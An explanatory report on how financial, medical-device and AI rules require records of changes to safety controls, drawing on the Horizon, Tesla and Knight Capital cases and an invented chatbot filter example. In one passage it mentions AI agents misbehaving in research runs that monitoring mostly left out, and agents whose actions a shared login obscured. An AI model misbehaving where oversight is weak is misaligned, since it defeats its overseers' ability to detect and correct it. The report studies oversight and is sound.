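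Sub-postmasters sued, and the High Court had to decide, among other questions, whether anyone outside a branch could alter its accounts. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that a transaction inserted this way could look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Post Office staff could also insert transactions, but only with a special account while physically in the branch.

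Much of the argument before the trial had been about one Fujitsu tool for inserting transactions. The tool had one documented use, to which the sub-postmaster had consented. Fraser called it a "sideshow" because Fujitsu staff had much broader powers. Everyone on one support team had held a role called APPSUP for many years, although according to Fujitsu's internal documents the team was not supposed to have it. Both sides' technical experts agreed that anyone with the role could do more or less whatever they wanted.

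Fujitsu had no logs of privileged users, the staff with wide powers, from before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when these users logged on and off but not what they did in between. The experts agreed that even the later logs were not a useful source of evidence about remote access. The accountancy firm E&Y had reported weaknesses in these controls in 2011, but Fujitsu did not correct them promptly.

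Fujitsu also kept forms for some changes to branch data. Fraser described this process as piecemeal and found that staff had issued a fair number of the forms after the changes had been made. Often the person who raised a form was also supposed to monitor the change. The forms may be good evidence of the changes they describe, but they can't show that no other changes were made.

The surviving logs show that staff used the APPSUP role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, which the Post Office's expert equated to about one person using it each working day. The Fujitsu witnesses described this use as support work and could give very little detail. Nobody could tell the court how many of those uses had altered a branch's accounts.

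The missing detail made it very hard for sub-postmasters accused of theft to defend themselves. They could see transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and those logs did not show how the central system worked. The Post Office could get fuller audit data, including the keys pressed in the branch, but it had to ask Fujitsu, which had a system of charges for such requests. A sub-postmaster might therefore have to explain an entry that somebody else could have made, with no reliable record to show whether they had. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes some people being held liable for small sums and others being wrongly imprisoned. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of their experiences.

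Fraser found a material risk that Horizon itself had caused shortfalls in the versions used from 2000 to 2017. Software bugs were a large part of his reasoning, so it would be wrong to conclude that Fujitsu staff caused most of the shortfalls. He also found that remote changes had affected branch accounts in some instances, but the records are so poor that it is probably impossible to say how often.

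The most useful record would have been a log of every privileged edit to a branch's accounts, with the old and new values, the time and the name of the person responsible. It would have shown whether anyone at Fujitsu had altered the accounts during the period of a disputed shortfall. It would not have revealed a bug, so an accused sub-postmaster whose accounts nobody at Fujitsu had altered would still have needed an investigation of the software.

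### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In 2019 a Tesla Model S crashed into a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and the driver admitted he had been distracted. To judge how far Tesla was also responsible, the court needed to know what Autopilot had detected and done before the impact.

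The car had captured much of this in a "collision snapshot", a package of video and vehicle data. Electrek (2025), a news site openly hostile to Tesla's conduct in the case, reports from the trial transcripts that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers within about three minutes, then deleted its own copy after the servers acknowledged the upload. Deleting a local copy after a successful upload is ordinary software design and is little evidence of anyone's motives. But it left the plaintiffs dependent on Tesla for the data, which Tesla said it could not find.

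The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had recovered data from damaged Teslas before. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes the Washington Post's account of how he opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within a few minutes he found important crash data flagged for deletion and proof that the snapshot had reached Tesla. According to The Spokesman-Review, Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

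The snapshot helped the plaintiffs. Data shown at trial indicated that Autopilot had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away while plotting a path through the parked vehicle, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Hit With $243 Million Verdict After Hacker Recovers Deleted Autopilot Crash*. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly liable. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports an award against the company of $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

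It is hard to tell how much the dispute over the data contributed to that second figure. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, but also the plaintiffs' argument that Autopilot's design was defective. Tesla filed motions to set the verdict aside and planned to appeal, so the award was not final.

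A record on Tesla's servers of the snapshot's arrival, its storage location and any later move or deletion would have ended the dispute over whether it existed. The plaintiffs could establish some of this only because the car had stored evidence of the upload.

The snapshot was an activity log, so it could not show why Tesla had made its earlier choices. One of the plaintiffs' main arguments was that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for. That restriction would have been much like a safety setting, and only a decision record would show why Tesla didn't impose it.

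### Comparing these cases with AI settings

Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told CBS News that Boeing's entire process had relied on people to enter a record. Under such a process, a mechanic can remove a bolt without leaving a trace in a database. Much of an AI system's change record can be created automatically, because a program that changes a filter threshold can save the old value, the new value and the time in the same operation. It can also reject a change that has no approval attached.

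Physical work can have similar barriers. Boeing and Spirit have designed devices that would prevent fitters from installing the sidewall panel over an unsecured plug, and lanyards that would leave removed bolts hanging in view. Both approaches make it harder to skip a step, but an AI company's barrier works only if staff can't change the setting some other way. Automatic logs also miss changes that should have happened but didn't, as when an engineer at the trading firm Knight Capital left one server out of a software update in 2012.

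Horizon is the better warning for AI companies because it was software from the start. Fujitsu could have recorded privileged users' actions automatically but for years did not. An AI company with logs like Fujitsu's would know when an engineer had opened the settings page but not which filter the engineer had loosened. Amazon's CloudTrail avoids this problem by recording the details of configuration requests. But even a detailed log is of limited use if many users appear in it under one name. The shared login at OpenAI's package store made it harder to connect an action with the agent responsible.

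A company that builds a product on another firm's model may also be in a position like a sub-postmaster's. When Azure's filter began to treat Donoher's unchanged prompt differently, any record of the reason was with Microsoft. He had far less at stake than a sub-postmaster, and Microsoft was not accusing him of anything.

Automation helps much less with the decisions themselves. A record of the advice to let OpenAI's June test continue depended on a person writing it down, as did the record of the removal at Boeing. The Boeing inspector signed off after checking the paperwork rather than the plug, much as Anthropic relied on a belief about its test machines instead of testing their connection.

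Missing software records can be harder to replace than missing factory records. The NTSB had no paperwork, but it could tell from the undamaged bolt holes that the bolts were absent, and from lines of dirt near the seal that the door plug had moved upwards on earlier flights. An overwritten threshold leaves no such marks. If nobody saved the old value in a log or a backup, investigators may have to infer it from the system's past behaviour, which they can do only if somebody kept the activity log.

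The people harmed may also have less evidence than the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, who had a computer from the wrecked car that an expert could copy and search. A chatbot user typically has only the conversation. The filter scores, thresholds and full system prompt are on servers belonging to the deployer or the provider. If those companies say the records don't exist, the user has no hardware from which an expert could try to recover them.

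## What do financial and medical-device rules require when a control is changed?

Trading firms and medical-device makers have less freedom than chatbot operators, who can often decide for themselves whether to record a new filter threshold. EU law requires trading firms to record who changed their software and who approved the change. A US securities rule requires brokers either to lock their electronic records or to be able to recover the original of any altered record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has rules on how companies keep records and approve changes. Regulators did not write these rules for system prompts or content filters, and some fit AI settings badly, but they have applied several of them long enough to show where companies fall short.

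### Who changed the trading software, and who approved it

In algorithmic trading, software decides when to send an order and at what price, with little or no human involvement. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets rules for firms that trade this way. Article 5(7), under *General Organisational Requirements*, requires them to keep records of "any material change" to their trading software. The records must show when the change was made, who made it, who approved it, and "the nature of the change".

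The maker and the approver of a change are separate items, so an entry that names only the account behind an update, as Amazon's CloudTrail does, would cover at most one of them. Under Article 5(2) of the regulation, a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of any algorithm that leads to order execution. Under Article 11, a designated person must review every material change to the live trading environment beforehand, in more depth for bigger changes. The firm must also have procedures for telling traders, compliance staff and risk managers when a system's functions change.

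Article 5(7) does not require a reason, the old value, test results or a retention period, all of which an investigator would want. A firm could describe "the nature of the change" as "raised the maximum order size" without giving the old or new limit. Many firms probably record more than the article requires.

Article 5 also doesn't define "material" or settle whether changing a setting counts as changing the software. If a firm raises its maximum order value from €1 million to €5 million in a settings file, the program's code stays the same, so the firm might claim that it has not changed the software. A regulator would probably answer that the limit determines what the software does. A company that had edited a system prompt or moved a filter threshold could also claim that its software was unchanged, so a similar rule for AI would need to mention settings explicitly.

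Article 15 deals with settings more directly. It requires pre-trade controls that block orders of abnormal price, value or volume. A firm may override a block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk-management function has verified the request and a designated person has authorised it. A waiver for OpenAI's decision to test models without its usual filters would need a different kind of limit, because that decision covered whole evaluations and thousands of actions, but the requirement for two separate checks would be easy to apply.

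Article 15 also requires a control that counts how many times a trading strategy has run. The system switches itself off at a set number of runs and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it on again, so the firm knows in advance who decides on a restart. OpenAI's account of its restart on 7 July 2026 omits who approved it. A similar rule would have made one person answerable for that decision, though it would not have required a written reason.

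Trading firms must also run automated surveillance for market manipulation, and Article 13 requires them to review it at least once a year. The review must check whether the system's "parameters and filters" are still adequate, including how well it limits both false alarms and missed cases. The staff of the invented chatbot company raised a threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 because of false alarms, which gave them a reason to look at that error but not at missed cases. A yearly review might have corrected that, though possibly months after the user came to harm.

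Under Article 4, firms that buy their software remain fully responsible for compliance and must have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. Donoher, the Azure customer whose filter began to behave differently without notice, had no changelog from Microsoft. A trading firm in his position would have had a legal reason to insist on one in its contract, although a small customer may have little power to negotiate this.

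### Keeping the earlier version of a record

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how brokers preserve their records. For years, brokers with electronic records had to store them in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). In November 2022 the SEC (2022) added an alternative, and brokers had to comply with the amended rule from May 2023.

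A broker that chooses the alternative may keep its records in an ordinary, editable system if the system keeps a complete audit trail. The current text of *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, requires the trail to include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each, the identity of the person responsible "if applicable", and anything else needed to re-create the original. Under either option, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. A broker that stays with WORM must also be able to account for how records entered the archive, because locking the archive preserves any false entries already in it.

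The SEC made the change because brokers ran their businesses from live systems and copied records into WORM storage only to satisfy the rule. The SEC acknowledged that its staff did not normally ask for the WORM copies unless they suspected that someone had altered a record.

Trade associations wanted the SEC to go further and had petitioned in 2017 for a general duty to have "appropriate systems and controls", the approach of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. The SEC refused because it wanted a specific result that examiners could test. An examiner can ask a broker for the original of an altered record and see whether the broker can produce it, but whether controls are "appropriate" is a matter of opinion. A testable requirement seems better for AI settings too, because a regulator could ask for the system prompt that was live at 09:00 on a given day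 and see whether the company can supply it.

Two details of the rule came from comments on the SEC's draft. One commenter pointed out that changes are often made by an automated process, so the SEC requires a person's identity only when a person made the change. It also accepts a unique identifier in place of a name. This is realistic, but an entry for a change made by a deployment program may comply without identifying anyone, even though somebody wrote the program's instructions.

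The SEC also dropped a proposed requirement that brokers be able to re-create interim versions of a record. It gave the example of a blotter, the daily list of a broker's trades. Software may update the underlying information all day, but the audit trail has to cover only the finished daily record. This works for trades because each one stays on the list, but it would work badly for settings. If the chatbot company raised its threshold to 0.70 at ten in the morning and returned it to 0.50 at four, an end-of-day record would show only 0.50.

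Rule 17a-4 has a more basic limit as a model for AI because it governs only how brokers preserve the records that securities rules require. The SEC wrote that the audit-trail option was not intended to create new recordkeeping requirements, so a broker doesn't need an audit trail for a setting that no rule requires it to record.

A few provisions of the financial rules come close to requiring configuration records. Brokers must keep many records for three or six years, but they must keep documents that describe a risk control until three years after they stop using it. Under a fixed three-year period, a company could delete the record of a threshold chosen at launch while that threshold was still in force.

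Another provision covers reports that flag unusual activity in customers' accounts. A broker may regenerate an old report on request instead of keeping it. If changes to its computer system have made this impossible, the broker must supply the parameters it used at the time. The broker must therefore be able to reconstruct a past configuration, but only for this kind of report and only going back 18 months.

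Brokers must also keep their business communications, including internal memoranda, for three years. They would therefore have to keep an email explaining why somebody loosened a control, even if the change record had no field for a reason. Ojewale and colleagues found that approvals at AI deployers are often spread over email threads and other tools. A similar duty would require deployers to keep that material available for investigators, though not to organise it.

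### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a technician failed to update one of eight servers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The servers ran a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one feature of this program, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when it had filled an order. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

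In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The flag still activated Power Peg on that server, while it activated the new code on the other seven.

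No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to. Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

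Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of its trading loss. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their automated connections to exchanges.

The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the losses. A change record might not have done so. An entry that met the EU's Article 5(7) would have given the date, the technician, the approver and the nature of the change, and readers would naturally have assumed that the change had reached all eight servers. Knight needed to compare the code on each server with the code it meant to have there. Such a comparison might also have helped during the 45 minutes, when staff removed the correct code from working machines. Anthropic's test environments needed the same kind of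 check in 2026.

The market access rule requires a written description of a broker's risk controls. Early versions of Knight's description omitted a trading group that generated a large share of its orders, and another trading desk was missing until July 2012, almost a year after the deadline. Reviewers had to spend significant time correcting the description before they could evaluate the controls. Knight also documented its first evaluation too poorly for later reviewers to notice what the evaluation had left out, including possible faults in the program that failed on 1 August.

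Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on data left over from a weekend test and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a check to its disaster-recovery list. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A decision record might have made this narrow response easier to challenge, but only if someone with the authority to object had read it.

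### New guidance for bank models

SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve, was the main US reference for banks' use of models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It adds little to the duties of someone who changes a safety setting. The regulators say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. Its two sentences on documentation recommend "adequate documentation", which can help a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions, but they do not list any fields to record.

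A footnote also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical model that estimates a borrower's risk of default, but not a chatbot that discusses the resulting mortgage offer with the borrower. The regulators leave the bank to choose suitable controls for the chatbot through its own risk management. The definition of a model also excludes simple fixed rules, so a list of forbidden words would not count.

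The guidance describes something like a waiver. Banks generally validate a model before using it, but an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. In that case, the regulators consider it sound practice to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. They do not specifically ask the bank to record who allowed the exception or when it ends.

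### Corrections that leave the first entry readable

The best-known audit-trail clause in US medical regulation is in Title 21, Part 11 of the federal regulations, which covers electronic records that companies keep under FDA rules. Section 11.10(e), in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, applies to systems where the people responsible for the records control who has access. It requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record the date and time when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes to a record "shall not obscure previously recorded information."

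If a laboratory analyst corrects a result from 4.8 to 5.1, the software must automatically add an entry to the audit trail, and a later reader must still be able to find the 4.8. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record it concerns and let FDA staff inspect and copy it. A separate paragraph of the rule requires a similar history for the system's documentation, so that a reader can tell which version of the operating instructions applied on a given day.

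The clause on audit trails does not require a reason for the change, and it doesn't expressly require the operator's name. Other paragraphs limit access to authorised people and require checks on what each person may do, so a company that complies with the whole section should normally know whose account made the change. If the clause were applied to a filter, the audit trail would preserve the old threshold, the new one and the time, but an investigator would have to look elsewhere for the explanation.

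The clause dates from 1997, and companies still struggle with it. Gabriel Buta, writing for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, calls it one of the most under-implemented requirements for computerised systems in the field. He writes that many teams consider it met once they log who changed what and when. He thinks the words "secure" and "shall not obscure" are harder to satisfy. A log that records these changes but that an administrator can edit would not meet the clause.

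In its guidance on Part 11, the FDA reported concerns that some readings of the rule would greatly increase the cost of compliance and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health. Audit trails were among the main areas of complaint. The agency responded by interpreting Part 11 narrowly and using discretion in enforcing several requirements, including the one for audit trails. Part 11 is therefore a good model for the wording of an audit-trail duty, but weaker evidence that a regulator can enforce such a duty strictly across an industry.

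### Laboratories with the audit trail switched off

The FDA still objects when a missing trail makes a company's data unreliable. *Audit Trail in the Centre of an FDA Warning Letter* describes a laboratory that tested medicines and their ingredients for other companies. An FDA inspector noticed that the audit trail on its chromatography instruments, which separate and measure the substances in a sample, had been on for only a few days. An employee confirmed that the laboratory had switched it on shortly before the inspection. The FDA had raised the same problem in 2016, and the laboratory had promised in writing to install audit trails. In its letter, the agency cited a drug-manufacturing rule on controlling computer systems.

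The inspector could discover this because the trail had a conspicuous starting date. The new trail had no record of what the laboratory's staff had done to their results before then. An AI regulator could likewise ask when a company's log begins and whether that date matches the product's launch. An operator using AWS Bedrock might have a late starting date through oversight rather than concealment, because Bedrock's full conversation logging is off by default.

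A second letter, quoted in Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter No Audit Trail Function Was Enabled*, concerned a gap in only one part of a system. The laboratory had a folder named "Test" with no audit trail, and its analysts could delete the methods and results they saved there. The inspector found that someone had deleted files from the folder and that the system overwrote the backups, so the company could not say what its analysts had tested, who had run the tests, or when the files had disappeared. The analysts may only have been practising or adjusting the instruments, but without a trail the company could not rule out that they had tested real samples until they got a result they liked.

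AI companies have equivalents of the "Test" folder. OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal coding work and mostly left out research runs, where the agents began to misbehave. People tend to watch test areas less because they expect fewer consequences there.

An audit trail can also be deleted along with the record it describes. Clinical Pathways' *FDA Warning Letter to Sponsor* (2025) reports on a November 2024 letter to a clinical trial's sponsor, in which the FDA objected to the deletion of patient-outcome data and its audit trails. The data measured the trial's main results.

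Turning on an audit trail is also of limited use if nobody reviews it. The FDA's February 2025 letter to the drug maker Aspen Pharmacare, described in *FDA Warning Letter on missing Audit Trails and Raw Data Review*, called for procedures to review all critical electronic data. Knight's 97 emails were accurate, and at least the first ones arrived more than an hour early, but nobody read them.

### Changing the design of a medical device

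Part 11 protects records, while the FDA's quality rule governs the decision to change a device. The current version of the quality rule took effect on 2 February 2026, according to MedDeviceGuide's *21 CFR 820* (2026). The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) revised the rule mainly by adopting ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers' quality systems.

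Makers of all medium- and high-risk devices must follow the standard's clause 7.3, on design and development. eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system* extends it to low-risk devices "automated with computer software". If a manufacturer fails to comply, its device is legally "adulterated", and the company can face regulatory action even if the device has hurt no one.

In an invented example of how the clause works, a company sells software that examines brain scans and alerts doctors to a possible stroke. Hospitals complain about false alarms, so the company wants to raise the score at which the software sends an alert. ComplianceQuest's *Document Design Development Changes*, a checklist based on the standard, lists the steps. The company must first determine how significant the change is for the device's function, performance, usability, safety and intended use. It must then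 review the change, verify and validate it as appropriate, and approve it before putting it into effect. Verification checks that the device still meets its specification, and validation checks that it still does what its users need. The company keeps records of the change, the review and any action that follows.

The chatbot company in the earlier example made much the same change for much the same reason, and may have had only two numbers on file. The stroke company would need at least some assessment of the strokes its software would now miss. Of the duties in finance and medicine described so far, this duty comes closest to requiring a decision record, although a company could still file a poor assessment.

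The duty falls on the manufacturer. If a hospital raises the threshold through the device's settings menu, it has not changed the manufacturer's design, so the design file will not record the adjustment. Investigators would depend on the hospital's records or on a log in the device. AI deployers that choose their own filter thresholds are in much the same position as the hospital.

The quality rule is more specific about repairs and complaints. eCFR's *Control of records* requires a service record to include the date, who did the work, what they did, and any test and inspection data. These are almost exactly the details that investigators of the Alaska Airlines door plug lacked. For complaints about a possible device failure, the manufacturer may skip an investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint, but it must record why the earlier investigation is enough. Neither Article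 5(7) nor Part 11 requires this kind of record of a decision to do nothing further.

### A written reason for not telling the regulator

Similarly, Part 806 of the FDA's regulations requires manufacturers to promptly report some corrections and removals of devices already in use. The main exemption, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, is for changes that improve a device's performance or quality without reducing a risk to health. Manufacturers must keep a record of every correction and removal, whether or not they have to report it.

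This leaves the company to judge whether its own fix was a safety matter. The stroke company might release an update that lowers the alert threshold again and describe it as a performance improvement. If the old threshold had been missing strokes, the FDA would want to know, but the company has an interest in concluding that there was no risk to report.

Section 806.20 requires a company that does not report an action to keep a written record of it. According to the eCFR, the record must identify the device and describe the events that led to the action, what the company has done, and what it still expects to do. It must also contain a "justification for not reporting" the action, including conclusions and any follow-ups, and someone must review and evaluate that justification. An inspector can later compare the company's reasoning with what it knew at the time.

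The same format would have suited the alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when on-call staff advised that a test did not have to stop. The justification, conclusion, list of follow-ups and reviewer's name would fit on half a page.

However, section 806.20 applies only to companies that have corrected or removed a device. If a company receives a warning and makes no correction, the section does not require a record, and any record of that decision must come from the rules about complaints.

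### Approving a range of changes in advance

Reviewing each change separately becomes slow when a manufacturer expects to update its AI model often, so the FDA allows predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer submits the plan with its original application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the covered changes without a new application. The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

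According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan should have three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, an explanation of how it will develop, validate and implement them, and an assessment of their impact.

The stroke company's plan might allow it to set the alert threshold anywhere between two stated scores, provided the software still finds a required share of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. The FDA would review the range and the test once. The company could then change the threshold within that range as often as it liked, running the test each time, and would need to return to the FDA only to go outside the range. It would still need to log each change in its own records so that someone could later establish which threshold was in force when a doctor missed a stroke.

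A plan of this kind is a decision record written before the change, when the company has time to think and is not under pressure from customers. Its weakness is that the company has to foresee what could go wrong. If the fixed set of scans comes from hospitals whose patients differ from those of later customers, the software could keep passing the test while missing more strokes in practice. The plan should therefore say what evidence from actual use would suspend the permission.

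### The fields compared

These are the fields that five of the rules require when a company changes a control or a record:

| Field | EU trading rules, Article 5(7) | SEC Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | 21 CFR 11.10(e) | FDA quality rule, design changes | 21 CFR 806.20, unreported corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | Not named | Original must be recoverable | Must stay readable | Not named | Not named |
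| New value | Only "the nature of the change" | Yes | Yes | Record of the change | Description of the action |
| Time | Yes | Date and time | Date and time | Not named | Not named |
| Maker | Yes | If a person made the change | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Approver | Yes | Not named | Not named | Approval before the change | Someone must review the justification |
| Reason | Not named | Not named | Not named | Assessment of significance | Why the company did not report |
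| Test evidence | Not named | Not named | Not named | Verification and validation, as appropriate | Not named |
| Retention | None given in Article 5 | Three or six years for many records | As long as the record itself | Set under ISO 13485 | Two years beyond the device's expected life |

A predetermined change control plan provides the approval and the test method before a change is made, and leaves the manufacturer to record the other fields later. The bank guidance requires none of these fields.

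All five rules require some record of what changed, and three also require the time of the change. The two rules about preserving records protect the old value, but the rules about approving changes mostly don't mention it. A company subject to only one kind of rule could therefore have a full history of a setting without any approvals, or approvals that don't show what the setting was before.

Test evidence is the field most often missing, since only the quality rule requires it. Three of the five rules also do not call for a reason. Only section 806.20 explicitly requires a justification, but the company has to justify its decision not to report a correction rather than the correction itself. Regulators may have assumed that they could question staff or read their emails. But the Boeing and Fujitsu investigations show that staff may be able to say little about routine work several years,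 or even several months, later.

Some of these fields would transfer easily to AI settings that change many times a day. Software can save the old value, the new value and the time with almost no effort from staff, as long as it saves every change and not just the day's final value. The maker of the change is harder to record, because a program will often make it directly. A useful entry would identify the program, its version and the person who approved the rules it was following.

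Requirements for individual approval and fresh test evidence are poorly suited to AI safety settings that change often. If a program adjusts a filter 40 times a day, a manager who has to approve each adjustment will soon approve them without looking, and a full validation may take longer than the setting lasts. It would make more sense for the manager to approve a range and a test, as in the FDA's plans, and for software to log each change within the range. Switching a filter off completely, or giving an agent internet access, should be rare enough for someone to review each case.

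The EU's restriction to "material" changes also causes problems when changes are small and frequent. An operator could move a threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 in 20 steps of 0.01, and each step might look too minor to record or review. Comparing each new value with the last approved value, rather than the previous day's, would expose the drift.

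## What do AI laws require to be recorded?

Laws written for AI should suit AI settings better than the trading and medical-device rules do. We can check this by applying each law to the invented chatbot company, whose staff raised the self-harm threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 because of false alarms. For each law, we ask whether the company would have had to record the change and, if so, the reason for it.

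The EU's AI Act probably doesn't require a company to log a change to an ordinary chatbot's filter or record the reason for it, because such a chatbot falls outside the part of the Act that requires logs. If the filter belonged to a system that the Act treats as high-risk, the company would probably have to log the change from December 2027 and might have to record some of its reasoning. A voluntary EU code for the most advanced models comes closer to requiring a reason. Laws in California and New York cover developers' published safety policies, not individual settings.

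### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The main record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes the high-risk uses as those in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The products are ones that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, when AI performs a safety function in them.

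The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, and those for products a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed both because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with a listed use and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

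The Act's record-keeping duties may also shrink for some products. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the Act does, and it may limit several of the Act's duties there, including those on logs and document retention. A company like the maker of the stroke software might then keep some of its records under the EU's medical-device law instead.

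Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its use than on its technology. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs and rank applicants. That system is high-risk because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. The invented chatbot answers whatever people type and has no listed purpose, so it is probably not high-risk, even though one of its filters handles messages about suicide. Its operator must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. That duty, which the law firm Cooley says applies to new systems from August 2026, doesn't require the operator to keep a history of the filters.

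Some systems with a listed use can also be exempt from the high-risk rules, for instance if they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider using this exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. This resembles the written justification the FDA requires when a company doesn't report a correction. The assessment covers how the provider classified the system, but not later changes to its settings.

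Systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Changing a threshold could therefore bring an older system under the record-keeping duties. The provider first judges whether the change is significant, and until the duties apply, it doesn't have to keep the evidence others would need to check that judgement.

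One recent rule does apply to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. For systems not intended for this, the ban applies to the provider if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list content filters as one possible safeguard and state that safeguards should "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it less likely. The ban doesn't require a provider to log its filter thresholds, but a provider that had loosened an image filter would struggle to show that its safeguards were effective without knowing which threshold was in force.

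### What the logs must capture

Suppose the company adapts its self-harm filter for a service that sorts emergency calls, a use on the high-risk list. Calls that score 0.50 or above go to the front of the queue. Staff then raise the threshold to 0.70.

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to monitor the system in use and to identify situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification".

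*Article 12*, an annotated edition by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the Act's definition of a substantial modification. It is a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

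If the original assessment covered every threshold from 0.40 to 0.80, the move to 0.70 is not a substantial modification. If the assessment covered only 0.50, and the service now misses so many urgent calls that it no longer meets the Act's accuracy requirement, the move is a substantial modification. The provider may not know which case applies until it tests the new threshold. Article 12 covers situations that "may result in" a substantial modification, so the safer reading is that the system should log every change to a threshold like this one. The article doesn't apply yet, and no court has ruled on this question.

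Even on that reading, Article 12 wouldn't require much detail. It doesn't mention the old value, the approver or the reason for a change. It specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

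The words "technically allow" may also leave a gap, because an optional logging feature might satisfy them even if it is off by default, like the conversation log in Amazon Bedrock. Other articles require companies to keep the logs that a system generates, but the system doesn't generate an optional log unless someone turns it on.

### Are event logs enough?

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that Article 12 requires more than it lists. It calls ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors "conformance-insufficient" where people and AI work together. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from human oversight that nobody exercised, and that an event log can look normal during such failures. The paper proposes that logs also record when authority passes between a person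 and the system, when someone checks the system's work, and who owns the final decision.

It illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. These examples show what the extra records would contain, but they are weak evidence that the law already requires those records.

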